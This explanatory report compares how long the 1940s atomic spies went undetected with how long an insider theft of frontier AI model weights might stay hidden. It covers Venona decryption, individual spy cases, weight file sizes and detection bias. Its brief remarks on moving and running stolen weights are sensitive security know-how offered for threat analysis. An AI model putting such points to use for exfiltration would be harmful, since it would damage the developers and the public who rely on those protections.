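# How Long Theft Stays Hidden: Atomic Spies and Stolen AI Model Weights

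## What is being compared, and what counts as detection?

The atomic spies were scientists, technicians and couriers who passed secrets of the American and British nuclear weapons programme to the Soviet Union in the 1940s. Most worked inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb, or carried material for people who did. The best known is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The authorities identified most of the spies only years later, several after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

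The most capable AI systems are usually called frontier models. An employee with the right access at a company that builds them might copy the file containing a trained model for a rival company or a foreign government. The obvious lesson from the atomic spy cases is that such a theft can stay hidden for years. Whether that lesson applies to AI models depends on what the thief takes in each case and on what "hidden" means.

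As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a covert theft of a frontier model by an insider. The nearest cases are leaks. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, describes at least one, and perhaps two, irreversible leaks of a model that ranked among the best of its day. One model belonged to Meta and the other to the French company Mistral. Both leaks became known because copies circulated in public, which a thief working for a rival would try to avoid. The AI half of the comparison therefore has to rest on related cases, research into detection methods, and argument.

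### A file that runs

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training until the model performs well. To answer a question, a computer loads the weights and combines them with the user's text in a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are stored as an ordinary file or folder of files. RAND singled them out for protection because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. Someone who has the file doesn't need any of the resources that rebuilding the model would require.

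The size of the file follows from a simple rule:

file size ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A trillion parameters at one byte each therefore take up about one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Kimi K2, a model of that kind that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download, takes up 958.52 gigabytes (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). The number of bytes per parameter matters as much as the number of parameters. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, which would come to 1.4 terabytes. Its files actually take up 1.56 terabytes, partly because Moonshot kept some of the parameters at higher precision (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). K3 therefore has nearly three times as many parameters as K2 but takes up only about 1.6 times the space. Developers of closed models seldom publish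 such figures, but new models still have around a trillion parameters. Mistral released one in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

A terabyte is awkward to move out of a guarded network, and RAND expected the size of frontier models to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. But a terabyte also fits on a portable drive, and a thief doesn't have to take the file at full size. Willison relays a report from the developer Awni Hannun that a version of K2 compressed to four bits per parameter ran at a usable speed on two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

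Besides the file, a thief needs a small number of specialised computers to run it and knowledge of the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations into which the weights fit. For K2 as released, the smallest standard set-up is 16 data-centre GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation), according to vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* gives a minimum of eight newer GPUs for K3 and also calls for a build of the program adapted to that model. No such build would be public for a stolen closed model, so the thief would have to take the company's own code as well or work out the architecture. RAND thought that someone might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and pointed out that it is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

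It is hard to say how long all this takes without a real case, but open releases give a rough idea. When Willison wrote about K3 on 27 July 2026, as its weights came out, seven providers were already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter. A thief would be slower, because those providers had published instructions to follow and possibly advance notice, but the work would probably still take closer to weeks than years.

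### What the atomic spies handed over

Spies gave the Soviet Union designs, measurements and production methods, not a finished bomb. In September 1945 Fuchs told his courier, the chemist Harry Gold, how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and described ideas for improved weapons. According to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet project, received a detailed plan of the plutonium implosion bomb a month later. In this type of bomb, explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates. Other spies supplied sketches of laboratory experiments and ways of purifying plutonium. Soviet scientists still had to make the plutonium, check the design and build the device, and the first test came nearly four years after Beria received the plan. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian publications, describes hundreds of research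 institutes, design bureaus and plants at work on the project, and also calls the intelligence very valuable.

Soviet physicists and intelligence veterans disagree about how to divide the credit for the first Soviet bomb. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that Soviet intelligence, and not Soviet physicists, produced it. They also pointed to the nuclear physics done in the Soviet Union before 1941, in a lecture described in *Soviet scientists speak out*. Yuli Khariton had helped design the bomb, and he and the intelligence veterans both had reputations to defend. The dispute matters less for the comparison with AI than it might seem, because even on the intelligence service's account, somebody in the Soviet Union had to make the plutonium.

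A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar distinction within AI, between model weights and the know-how that goes into building models. A stolen weight file gives the thief "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen training method is useful only to a group with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. By that distinction, most of what the atomic spies passed on was know-how, whereas a stolen model is closer to a finished weapon that its new owner can copy at will.

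This changes the consequences of a delay in detection. After an atomic theft, the United States in principle had years to discover it and respond before a Soviet bomb existed. After a theft of weights, that interval could shrink to weeks. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that certain insights are strategically worth more than any single model. Their holder can apply them to successive generations of models, while a weight file contains only one model, which becomes outdated.

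The two kinds of secret are also stolen in different ways. A physicist who understood the bomb could describe much of it from memory in a conversation. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, so an insider who wants the weights has to make a machine read and write a very large file, which gives the owner at least a chance of recording the act. In both cases, though, the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the owner won't notice anything missing.

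### Four dates

Accounts of spying often fail to distinguish four dates. The first is the theft, which in the 1940s cases means the first handover of secrets and otherwise means copying data out of an organisation's systems without permission, which security specialists call exfiltration. The second is discovery, when the owner learns of the theft. The third is attribution, when the owner establishes who took the secrets or data and for whom. The fourth is the public or legal consequence, such as an arrest, a trial or a name in the newspapers. "Detection lag" here always means the time from the first theft to its discovery.

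A case can stop at any of these stages. Venona, the American programme that decrypted part of the Soviet intelligence cables of the 1940s, found traces of several sources at Los Alamos and elsewhere. Investigators never identified some of them, so those cases reached discovery but not attribution. Where the decrypts did point to a person, prosecutors could not use them in court because the programme was secret. All four dates exist for Fuchs. Signals intelligence identified him as a traitor, he confessed in 1950, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison on 1 March 1950, according to *What's the Context?* (2020).

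Even the starting date can be uncertain. In his confession, extracted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs wrote that at first he meant only to tell the Russian authorities that work on an atomic bomb was going on. A historian could date the theft from that message or from the first technical document. Counting from the first theft of any kind, as this report does, gives the longer lag.

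A recent case at an AI company has unusually clear dates, although it involves a microphone rather than a model. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone installed a hidden recorder in an executive conference room at OpenAI on about 28 September 2026, and staff found it on about 30 September. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and he appeared in court on 13 October, the day the complaint became public. The charge is still an allegation. The lag is about two days if measured to the discovery, eleven to the arrest and fifteen to the court appearance. Attribution came sometime between the discovery and the arrest. The case is weak evidence of how fast a company would notice a copied file, because the recorder was a physical object plugged into the back of a television,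 where someone could find it.

For a theft of weights, the gaps could be much wider. In one invented timeline, an employee copies a model on 1 March 2027, and a rival has it running by 1 April. On 1 September, auditors find an unexplained transfer in old access logs. On 1 March 2029, investigators conclude that the employee was responsible, and prosecutors announce charges a year later.

| Counted from | Counted to | Length |
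|---|---|---|
| Copying | Discovery | 6 months |
| Copying | Attribution | 2 years |
| Copying | Public charges | 3 years |
| Discovery | Attribution | 18 months |
| Rival's first use | Discovery | 5 months |

All five figures describe the same theft, and a writer could call any of the first three "the time it took to catch the spy". Historians of espionage tend to count to an arrest or a confession, while a company's security team would count to its first alarm. Comparing three years for a spy with six months for a company would therefore make the company look six times as fast, even if only the end point differed.

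### Thefts nobody knows about

*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that, after the arrest, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or exfiltrated model weights. There is no reason to doubt the statement, but a company that had lost its weights without noticing could truthfully say the same.

The main trouble with any list of known lags is that it includes only thefts that somebody has discovered. Suppose insiders commit ten thefts in the same year. Five come to light after one, two, three, four and five years, and the other five stay hidden for twenty. A historian writing in the tenth year sees five cases with an average lag of three years, but the true average is eleven and a half. If the other five never come to light, there is no true average, and the historian still gets three years.

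Medical researchers face a milder form of this problem when they measure survival and some patients are still alive at the end of the study. They can correct for these cases, which statisticians call censored, because they know how many there are. Undetected thefts are a harder problem because their number is unknown, which statisticians call truncation. Correcting for them would need an assumption about how long thefts stay hidden, which is what we are trying to find out. The known lags still show that thefts can stay hidden for at least that long, but not how long a typical theft stays hidden.

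The distortion is also stronger for AI than for the bomb. Historians have had some eighty years to find atomic spies, with help from decrypted cables and Soviet records, and the public learned of one of them, George Koval, only in 2007. A model stolen in December 2024 cannot have a known lag of more than two years by December 2026. Any short lags in AI cases so far may therefore only reflect how recent the cases are. On the other hand, a company that stops a thief within the hour may never tell anyone, and the absence of these quick catches from the public record makes lags look longer. Nobody outside the companies knows how many there have been.

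### What the comparison has to answer

How long a theft of model weights would stay hidden depends on two things. The first is whether the owner would notice the copying, given that a terabyte has to move and that the insider may be authorized to handle the file. The second is whether the rival's use of the model would reveal the theft if the copying did not. A nuclear test is hard to conceal from other governments, but a company can put a stolen model behind its own product or use it only for internal work. A separate question is whether detection years later would still help, either because the prospect of it would deter an insider or the rival behind the theft, or because the owner could still limit the damage.

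## How long did the atomic spies go undetected?

Historians can now name at least ten people who passed secrets of the American or British bomb programme to the Soviet Union. For six of them, there is enough evidence to reconstruct all four dates, at least roughly. The six are Fuchs; Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos who began at about 19; David Greenglass, an Army machinist at the same laboratory; Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Montreal; and George Koval and Oscar Seborer, two soldiers whom the Army posted to the Manhattan Project because of their technical training. In the table, attribution means that the authorities had the right name, whether or not they could prove it in court.

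| Spy | First theft | Discovery | Attribution | Public exposure | Theft to attribution | Theft to public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn May | early 1945 | September 1945 | September 1945 | March 1946 | about 7 months | about 1 year |
| Greenglass | November 1944 or January 1945 | June 1950 | June 1950 | June 1950 | 5½ years | 5½ years |
| Fuchs | August 1941 or 1942 | 1947–49 | summer 1949 | February 1950 | 8 or 7 years | 8½ or 7½ years |
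| Hall | October 1944 | 1949 or January 1950 | 1949 or January 1950 | July 1995 | about 5 years | nearly 51 years |
| Koval | late 1944 | 1954 | 1954 | November 2007 | about 10 years | 63 years |
| Seborer | 1944 or 1945 | 1954 or 1955 | 1955 | September 2019 | 10–11 years | 74–75 years |

The dates of the first thefts are the least certain. The National Archives says Fuchs volunteered his services in 1942. But a Soviet intelligence file quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his recruitment to August 1941 and his first delivery to September, and The Independent reported that declassified papers also showed him active in 1941. The Soviet file is probably more reliable, since it comes from the service that ran him. Either way, he was passing on British research at that point. Counting from his move to the United States in 1943, his theft of American secrets went undetected for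 about six years.

The date Greenglass began depends on what counts as a theft. At the 1951 trial of his sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius, he testified that he had described the laboratory and its scientists to his wife in November 1944, and had written notes and drawn sketches for Julius in January 1945. Hall's start is clearer, but the date he was identified is uncertain. He met a Soviet agent in New York in October 1944, and a Soviet cable of 12 November gave his real name. Accounts differ on whether American codebreakers read that name in 1949 or in January 1950. *The Venona Story*, the National Security Agency's history of the decryption programme, dates his exposure only to between 1948 and 1951. This uncertainty changes Hall's lag to attribution by no more than a year or so, and doesn't affect the 45 years that then passed before the public heard of him.

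Hall, Greenglass, Koval and Seborer all left the bomb programme in 1946, so they had no atomic secrets left to steal by the time the FBI had their names. But according to The National Archives, Fuchs kept meeting his Soviet contacts until 1949, the year the codebreakers' work led to him.

### Koval

Koval grew up in Sioux City, Iowa, and moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932. He studied chemistry in Moscow, and in 1940 the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, sent him back to the United States to collect information on chemical weapons. The US Army then drafted him and trained him in engineering, knowing nothing of his years in Moscow. In August 1944 it posted him to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. He monitored radiation there, which took him all over the site. In June 1945 he moved to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that made the polonium initiator,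 a small device that helps start the chain reaction in a plutonium bomb.

He left the Army in 1946 and turned down an offer to stay on in Dayton, where a peacetime security check might well have uncovered the lies in his Army papers. In October 1948, still using his real name as he had all along, he sailed for France on a passport good for six months' travel and never came back.

The FBI began looking for Koval in 1954, apparently while investigating somebody else. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, agents filled more than a thousand pages with interviews and stray leads, including a postcard from Argentina and a reported sighting in Paris. The file contains no conclusions about what he had done, so it is hard to tell how much the FBI learned. One Army friend, Arnold Kramish, worked out from the FBI's questions that Koval must have been a spy. The table's date of 1954 is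 therefore an early estimate of when he was detected, since it marks only when the FBI was after the right man. By then he had been out of reach for more than five years, and the Soviet Union had tested a bomb whose initiator, the Russian Defence Ministry's newspaper later wrote, followed his "recipe".

The public learned about Koval from Russia. In 2002 the Russian historian Vladimir Lota described a GRU agent with the codename Delmar, and in November 2007 President Vladimir Putin gave Koval a posthumous medal and identified him as Delmar. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Putin, a former KGB officer, may have heard of Koval only the year before, at the opening of a GRU museum. The FBI's file on Koval was inconclusive, so the public might still not know about him if the Russian government had kept quiet.

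### Seborer

The Army sent Oscar Seborer, an electrical engineering student from New York, first to Oak Ridge and then, in December 1944, to Los Alamos. He worked there on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators and stayed until 1946. *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, by the historians Klehr and Haynes (2019), reconstructs what happened next, mostly from FBI files.

Security officials looked at Seborer several times but did not discover the theft. In August 1949 his commanding officer at a Navy sonar laboratory recommended removing him as a security risk, but a review board overturned the recommendation three weeks later. Another officer reported him at his next job. The complaints were about his communist associations, and nobody reviewing them found any sign of espionage. He resigned in June 1951 and sailed for Europe in July with his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife and her mother. They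 had booked the passage in February, which suggests to Klehr and Haynes that they did not leave in a panic. The next year all four crossed secretly into the Soviet bloc.

The FBI got its first hint in November 1954, when Jack Childs, a communist secretly working for the Bureau, heard a Canadian party official ask a party lawyer named Isidore Needleman how to spell "Seborer". Over the following year, Needleman told Childs that Oscar Seborer had been in New Mexico, and then wrote in a note, which he burned afterwards, "He handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb." *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* (Carr, 2020) therefore dates the discovery to 1955, when the FBI learned why the Seborers mattered, rather than to the first hint in 1954.

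The FBI could do little about Seborer once it had identified him. He was in East Germany, and asking about him openly in New York might have led Needleman to suspect Childs, one of the Bureau's best sources on the party's dealings with Moscow. The FBI released the relevant papers in 2011, but they were a few dozen pages among tens of thousands, and Klehr and Haynes did not publish the story until 2019. Seborer had died in Moscow in 2015, and a representative of the Russian security service attended his funeral.

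Seborer's lag is the longest of the six, but he was not necessarily the most important spy. Klehr and Haynes could establish only that he "provided something". A 1947 KGB message described his group as hardly used, although Needleman's boast and the Soviet medal Seborer received in 1964 suggest he contributed more. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos with access to its classified library, concluded that Seborer had only a limited view of the project and that Fuchs did by far the most damage.

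One piece of evidence suggests that the detection lag for Koval or Seborer may have been much shorter than ten years. In 1944 the FBI secretly searched the New York apartment of Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Klehr and Haynes think the notes could have come from Koval, and point out that Seborer was working there too. If either man was the source, the government learned within about a year, perhaps within months, that information had been stolen, but took another decade to identify the spy.

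### Nunn May

Nunn May worked at the Montreal laboratory of the British and Canadian atomic project. In his confession of February 1946, he said the Soviets had first approached him about a year earlier. He gave the GRU a written report and tiny samples of enriched uranium and of uranium-233, another fissile form of the metal. On 5 September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a GRU code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, left with papers about the embassy's agents. Canadian and British officials soon identified one of the agents as Nunn May. They watched him for several months, hoping to catch his next contact, and the British police arrested him in March 1946.

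Seven months is by far the shortest lag in the table, but it had very little to do with Nunn May's precautions or the laboratory's security. He was exposed because Gouzenko happened to work in the office that handled the reports and left when he did. Nothing in the case suggests that anyone in Montreal was about to notice. The figure also depends on counting from 1945. By some accounts, Nunn May passed on an American report about possible German radiological weapons in 1942, while he was still in Britain, which would make the lag about three years.

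### What six cases can show

Across the six, the average lag from theft to attribution is about six and a half years. The average lag to public exposure is about 34 years, but that figure is close to useless because three became public within nine years and the other three took more than fifty.

The average also depends on when it is calculated. In 1990, a reader of the published histories would have found only Nunn May, Greenglass and Fuchs, with an average of about five years from theft to exposure. Hall, Koval and Seborer had started spying at about the same time as Greenglass, but the histories did not yet include them. Adding them raised the average nearly sevenfold.

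The average lag to attribution is less absurd, but it rests on fewer independent cases than it seems. The authorities identified Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass within about eighteen months of each other, and all three identifications stemmed from decrypted Soviet cables. Fuchs's case led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold, who led it to Greenglass. If the codebreakers had made their progress three years later, all three lags would probably have been longer. If they had made none, the three spies might never have been identified. The three lags are therefore closer to a single observation of how long it took to read Soviet cables than to independent evidence of how long a spy can hide.

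These six are also not a fair sample of the spies who were caught. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, by Klehr and Haynes, describes Clarence Hiskey, a Manhattan Project chemist whom the FBI and Army intelligence identified as a Soviet source years before the famous cases became public. He is much less well known than Fuchs, so a table built from famous names leaves him out. The public learned of two other spies, both in Britain, only decades after they began spying on the project. Melita Norwood and Engelbert Broda, an Austrian physicist at Cambridge, were Moscow's chief sources on the Manhattan Project from 1942 until early 1944, according to Haynes and Klehr's *Spy Mystery Solved* in the Washington Examiner. Norwood became publicly known in 1999, 57 years after 1942, and Broda in 2009, 67 years after, when the two historians named him in their book *Spies*.

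The spread doesn't support an average, but it does support the weaker claim that insiders in one of the most heavily guarded programmes of its time could take secrets for years without the owner learning their names. In these six cases, a decrypted cable, a defector, an informant or another suspect's case led the authorities to the spies. An AI company's experience should be compared with the lag to attribution, or to discovery where that came earlier. The long lags to public exposure mostly reflect how long governments kept quiet about what they knew, which in Seborer's case was 64 of the 74 or 75 years.

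### Covernames without names

Soviet officers used covernames for their sources in cables, and many of these have still not been matched to real names. The National Security Agency's history, reprinted in 2019, describes one atomic source, PERS, as important "but still unidentified". It calls the role of another person, VEKSEL, "uncertain but troubling", and says a number of other covernames connected with atomic espionage remain unresolved.

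The entry for PERS is out of date. The Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014) identifies PERS, or "Persian", as Russell McNutt, an engineer who worked on the design of the Oak Ridge uranium plant. PERS is not "Perseus", a spy whom Soviet intelligence veterans made up. Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, had copied extracts from the service's files into notebooks, where the covername appears next to McNutt's name. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev published the identification in *Spies*. Outsiders can't check the notebooks against the files, which remain closed, but the details in the decrypted cables also fit McNutt.

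McNutt passed on his first material in about February 1944, so attribution took 65 years. The FBI investigated him in 1950 and 1951 because he was a friend of Julius Rosenberg, but found nothing conclusive. He went on to a long career at Gulf Oil and died in February 2008, about a year before his spying became public. Haynes called the news "a total surprise", according to History News Network's *John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr Say Rosenberg May Have Enlisted Two Spies*.

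Adding McNutt to the six raises the average lag to attribution from about six and a half years to about fifteen, but raises the median only from just under seven years to eight. The median would be more than eighty years if eight of the unresolved covernames belonged to atomic spies of the same period, because more than half of the spies on the enlarged list would still be unidentified.

Nobody knows whether there were eight. More than half of the covernames in the Wilson Center's index are unidentified, but the index covers all kinds of Soviet activity in the United States, and not everyone with a covername was a spy. Soviet officers also gave covernames to President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill. Most of the unidentified covernames in the New York cables appear three times or fewer, according to the National Security Agency, so some may belong to people who did little or nothing. Having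 so few mentions also gives investigators very little to work from.

If any of these unidentified covernames belonged to real sources, their cases are what statisticians call censored. The government learned of the theft when it read the cable, but some eighty years later it still hasn't identified the spy. These cases can at least be listed as "more than eighty years". A spy who appears only in cables that nobody could read can't be listed at all, and most of the cables were unreadable. Of the KGB's messages from New York to Moscow, the codebreakers could read 49 percent for 1944, 15 percent for 1943 and 1.8 percent for 1942. Seborer was one of the spies they missed. Vassiliev's notebooks contain a 1947 message about a Los Alamos source called "Godsend", whom Klehr and Haynes take to be Seborer, but the codebreakers never decrypted it. Without Needleman's talk and Vassiliev's notes, Seborer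 would not be known even as an unidentified covername.

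## What exposed the atomic spies?

The evidence that exposed the atomic spies came mostly from the Soviet side. Soviet intelligence officers in the United States reported on their sources to Moscow by telegram, and the US government easily collected copies. The encryption should have made the copies useless, but according to the US Department of Energy's history *The VENONA Intercepts*, a Soviet procedural error gradually let American analysts read some of the messages.

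### Why a reused page breaks the cipher

A Soviet clerk encrypted each message by replacing every word or phrase with a number from a codebook, then adding random numbers from a one-time pad, a set of pages that only the sender and receiver had. The receiver subtracted the same random numbers and looked up the results in the codebook. Nobody can break this system if the clerks use each page only once, but the Soviet centre that made the pads apparently reused some pages, according to the National Security Agency's history.

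To see why that matters, suppose the codebook has four entries: "agent" is 12, "meeting" is 47, "report" is 63 and "Tuesday" is 85. One clerk sends "agent report" using a page that begins 74 09. The clerk adds the page's digits to the code digits one by one without carrying, so 7 + 4 gives 1 instead of 11. Another clerk then sends "meeting Tuesday" using a duplicate of that page.

| | First number | Second number |
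|---|---|---|
| Message A in code | 12 (agent) | 63 (report) |
| Pad page | 74 | 09 |
| Message A as sent | 86 | 62 |
| Message B in code | 47 (meeting) | 85 (Tuesday) |
| Same pad page | 74 | 09 |
| Message B as sent | 11 | 84 |
| B minus A, as sent | 35 | 22 |
| B minus A, in code | 35 | 22 |

Someone who intercepts only message A learns nothing from 86 62. It means "agent report" if the page began 74 09 and "meeting Tuesday" if the page began 49 87, and every random page is equally likely. An eavesdropper who has both messages can subtract A from B, which cancels the random numbers and leaves the differences between the two messages' code numbers. In this codebook, only "agent" and "meeting" are 35 apart in that order, and only "report" and "Tuesday" are 22 apart, so the eavesdropper can now read both messages.

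The analysts at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia, faced a much harder version of the problem. They had to work out which of several thousand telegrams shared a page, and they had no codebook to check their guesses against. But common words recur, so the same differences recur, and a correct guess about one message in a pair revealed part of the other.

Removing the pad left strings of code numbers that nobody at Arlington Hall could yet understand. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, reconstructed the codebook from the way Soviet clerks used the numbers. Benson (1995), a formerly top-secret internal agency history, describes the book for 1944 and 1945 as a one-part code, meaning that its words were numbered in alphabetical order, as in the toy example. If 47 is "meeting" and 63 is "report", then 55 must be a word that falls between them alphabetically. By April 1949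 the analysts had worked out 4,144 entries, about half of those they would ever recover, without a captured copy. The Army had found a partly burned Soviet codebook in Germany in 1945, but it belonged to an earlier system and was of no use until analysts broke that system in 1953.

### From the first break to the FBI

Gene Grabeel began the work on 1 February 1943. Late that year Richard Hallock found the weakness in Soviet trade telegrams. In November 1944 Cecil Phillips, Genevieve Feinstein and Lucille Campbell broke into another of the ciphers, without knowing that it was the KGB's. Nearly two more years passed before anyone could read parts of the messages. On 20 December 1946 Gardner read a two-year-old message listing the Manhattan Project's leading scientists.

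The FBI's main investigations did not begin until almost two years after that. Army intelligence cautiously told the Bureau about the programme in about September 1947 and passed on some translations over the following year. Regular cooperation began only in October 1948, when the FBI agent Robert Lamphere started working with Gardner. Until then, according to Benson, Gardner felt hindered by having no regular customer for his work, and at various times he had orders to keep his results from the Navy, the CIA, the British and even colleagues who were helping him. Some of the delay in the Venona cases therefore came from the government's secrecy about its discovery rather than from codebreaking. Fuchs was still passing secrets in October 1948.

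The analysts' success varied widely with a telegram's date and origin. They could read 23 of the nearly 1,300 messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1942, but about half of those from 1944, because more of the later messages shared pages. They could read only 1.5 percent of what the KGB's Washington office sent to Moscow in 1945. The GRU's messages were harder still. The analysts translated about fifty of its New York messages from 1943, and the National Security Agency reports that hundreds more remain unsolved. This may be why the cables did not expose Koval, who worked for the GRU. Fuchs and Hall appeared in the New York KGB messages from 1944, the group the analysts could read most fully.

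### From covername to name

A readable cable usually gave only a covername. The KGB chose some covernames carelessly. It called its agent Boris Moros FROST, and the Russian for frost is *moroz*. Other cables included real names. One named Hall, and another mentioned that the wife of a source called LIBERAL was named Ethel. For most identifications, the FBI had to collect whatever the cables revealed about a person's job, travels and family, and search its files for someone who fitted all of it.

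Gardner gave Lamphere a translation once it was about 60 percent complete, and Lamphere reported back on what the FBI had found. A confirmed name or place could help Gardner fill gaps in the text, which gave the FBI new facts to check. On 23 June 1950 Lamphere sent Gardner a list of 64 covernames with firm or tentative identifications and 206 without. The 64 included Soviet officials and American public figures who were not under suspicion, and only 34 were Americans who seemed to be working for the KGB.

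Analysts using this method could also identify the wrong person. In a footnote to one translation, an analyst identified the covername BUMBLE-BEE as Greenglass. Somebody later crossed out Greenglass's name and wrote in that of Walter Lippmann, a famous newspaper columnist. The National Security Agency considers the Lippmann identification correct.

### Fuchs

Fuchs appears in the cables first as REST and, from October 1944, as CHARLES. *A review of Atomic* (Dombey, 2010) retraces how investigators matched those covernames to him. The cables showed that the source knew about both uranium separation and the implosion bomb. Very few people in the Manhattan Project knew both subjects in detail. One was Rudolf Peierls, a German-born British physicist with a Russian wife. He was also a close friend of Fuchs and had written papers with him, and much of the evidence against Fuchs therefore fitted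 Peierls too.

Two cables pointed to Fuchs rather than Peierls. In the first, dated 15 June 1944, Soviet officers recorded receiving a report numbered MSN-12 from REST. British scientists working in New York had written the MSN series, and Fuchs had written number 12. In the second, dated 16 November 1944, Soviet officers wrote that CHARLES was at "Camp 2", their term for Los Alamos, and that he had flown to Chicago and telephoned his sister. Fuchs had visited the project's Chicago laboratory on official business late that year, while Peierls stayed at Los Alamos.

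Analysts broke most of the relevant messages in 1948 and 1949. Benson dates the identification to 25 August 1949, based on briefing notes by Oliver Kirby, who ran the Soviet section at Arlington Hall. Dombey, who used British files, puts it in September. The difference may reflect the extra time the British took to become certain.

The British security service, MI5, then intercepted the mail and tapped the telephones of both Fuchs and Peierls. The investigation of Fuchs "produced no evidence of his espionage", according to The National Archives' *Emil Julius Klaus FUCHS*, a description of MI5's prosecution file. In his confession, Fuchs said he had last handed over information in February or March 1949, at least five months before MI5 began listening, so there may have been nothing left to overhear.

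MI5 began questioning Fuchs in December 1949, and he confessed on 24 January 1950, according to the website of the American television series NOVA. Three days later he dictated a statement to his interrogator, William Skardon, and signed it. Skardon could confront him with details of his Soviet contacts, but prosecutors could not reveal the source of those details in court, and the conviction rested entirely on the confession. If Fuchs had kept denying everything, he might well have stayed free, as Hall did.

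Peierls, who was innocent, remained under some suspicion for years. MI5 closed its file on him in 1953, but in 1957 American authorities told Britain not to show him classified US information, and he gave up his consultancy at Harwell, the British nuclear research centre. In 1999 an article in *The Spectator* again presented him as a Soviet spy, connecting him with the covername PERS. Dombey and a colleague pointed out that the cables linked PERS to Oak Ridge, not Los Alamos, and they were proved right when PERS was later identified as McNutt.

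Fuchs was reluctant to expose his couriers, saying in his signed statement that he did not know whether he could do anything that might "give them away". He later identified Harry Gold, who led the FBI to Greenglass in June 1950. Greenglass then implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. When Lamphere sent his list to Gardner on 23 June, he still had no name for LIBERAL. Four days later he wrote on an added page that LIBERAL was probably Rosenberg.

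The analysts had known that covername since 1947, and the wife's first name for almost as long, but Kirby's notes from late 1949 still listed another man, Joel Barr, as a possible match. The timing suggests that an associate who talked led investigators to Rosenberg within days, after three years of work on the cables had failed to identify him. This isn't certain, because Gardner and Kirby both told Benson that Army intelligence had picked out Rosenberg before the FBI did.

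### What security checks missed

In these cases, exposure came from the receiving side: Soviet cables, people who left Soviet service, and associates who talked. This was true even of the two cases that owed least to Venona. The evidence against Nunn May was a document that Gouzenko took from the Soviet embassy. A Communist Party lawyer exposed Seborer by talking to an FBI informant. Security officials had already looked at Seborer more than once and found only communist associations.

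The British also had several chances to catch Fuchs through security checks. *What's the Context?* notes that he received clearance for the British atomic project in 1941, although he had been an active communist in Germany. After Gouzenko's defection, the British reviewed the people who had worked on the bomb. In January 1947, two years before Fuchs's last handover, MI5 told the Home Office that it would open his mail and that of Peierls. An internal memo described both men as "Germans of the refugee type". The authorities therefore suspected Fuchs more than two years before they identified him as a spy, but they did so because of his background, which he shared with Peierls, who was innocent.

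The FBI complained in its file on Fuchs that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme after the war, had never asked it to investigate him when he got access to restricted data. The Bureau could not recall the Commission ever asking for an investigation of any British or Canadian scientist. The FBI had an obvious interest in blaming someone else, and an investigation might have found no more than the British one did. But without one, the Americans relied on British clearances that had already failed.

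These cases suggest that security checks rarely exposed a spy once he had got past them and begun passing secrets. The cases do not show that laboratory security was useless, because it may have kept out or frightened off other spies, whom nobody can count. When security officers refuse a clearance or quietly move a suspect to a harmless job, historians are unlikely to write a book about it. Hiskey, the chemist identified years before the famous cases became public, is obscure partly because the authorities got to him early.

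The laboratories also could not investigate the people receiving the secrets. Los Alamos could search bags and question staff, but it could not intercept telegrams to Moscow, take in a defector from an embassy or run an informant inside the Communist Party. Its managers depended on intelligence agencies to discover the theft and tell them about it.

### Moscow finds out about Venona

The Soviet Union had sources inside these intelligence agencies too. In late 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier for the KGB, told the FBI that Moscow had learned a little about American work on its ciphers as early as 1944. OSTI dates Moscow's knowledge of Venona to 1949 and credits Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer secretly working for the KGB. That date is probably several years too late, because the KGB already had an agent at Arlington Hall.

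William Weisband, a fluent Russian speaker, had joined the section working on Soviet ciphers by early 1945. He used his language skill as a reason to wander about the section helping everyone. Gardner told Benson that Weisband had stood behind him and watched as he worked out the message listing the atomic scientists. If Weisband reported this, Moscow could have known about the breakthrough before the FBI did. No document shows exactly what he passed on, and he never confessed. But the KGB defector Anatoli Golitsyn later recalled hearing of a valuable agent in an American cipher service whose history closely matched Weisband's, though Benson wondered whether the match was "too perfect".

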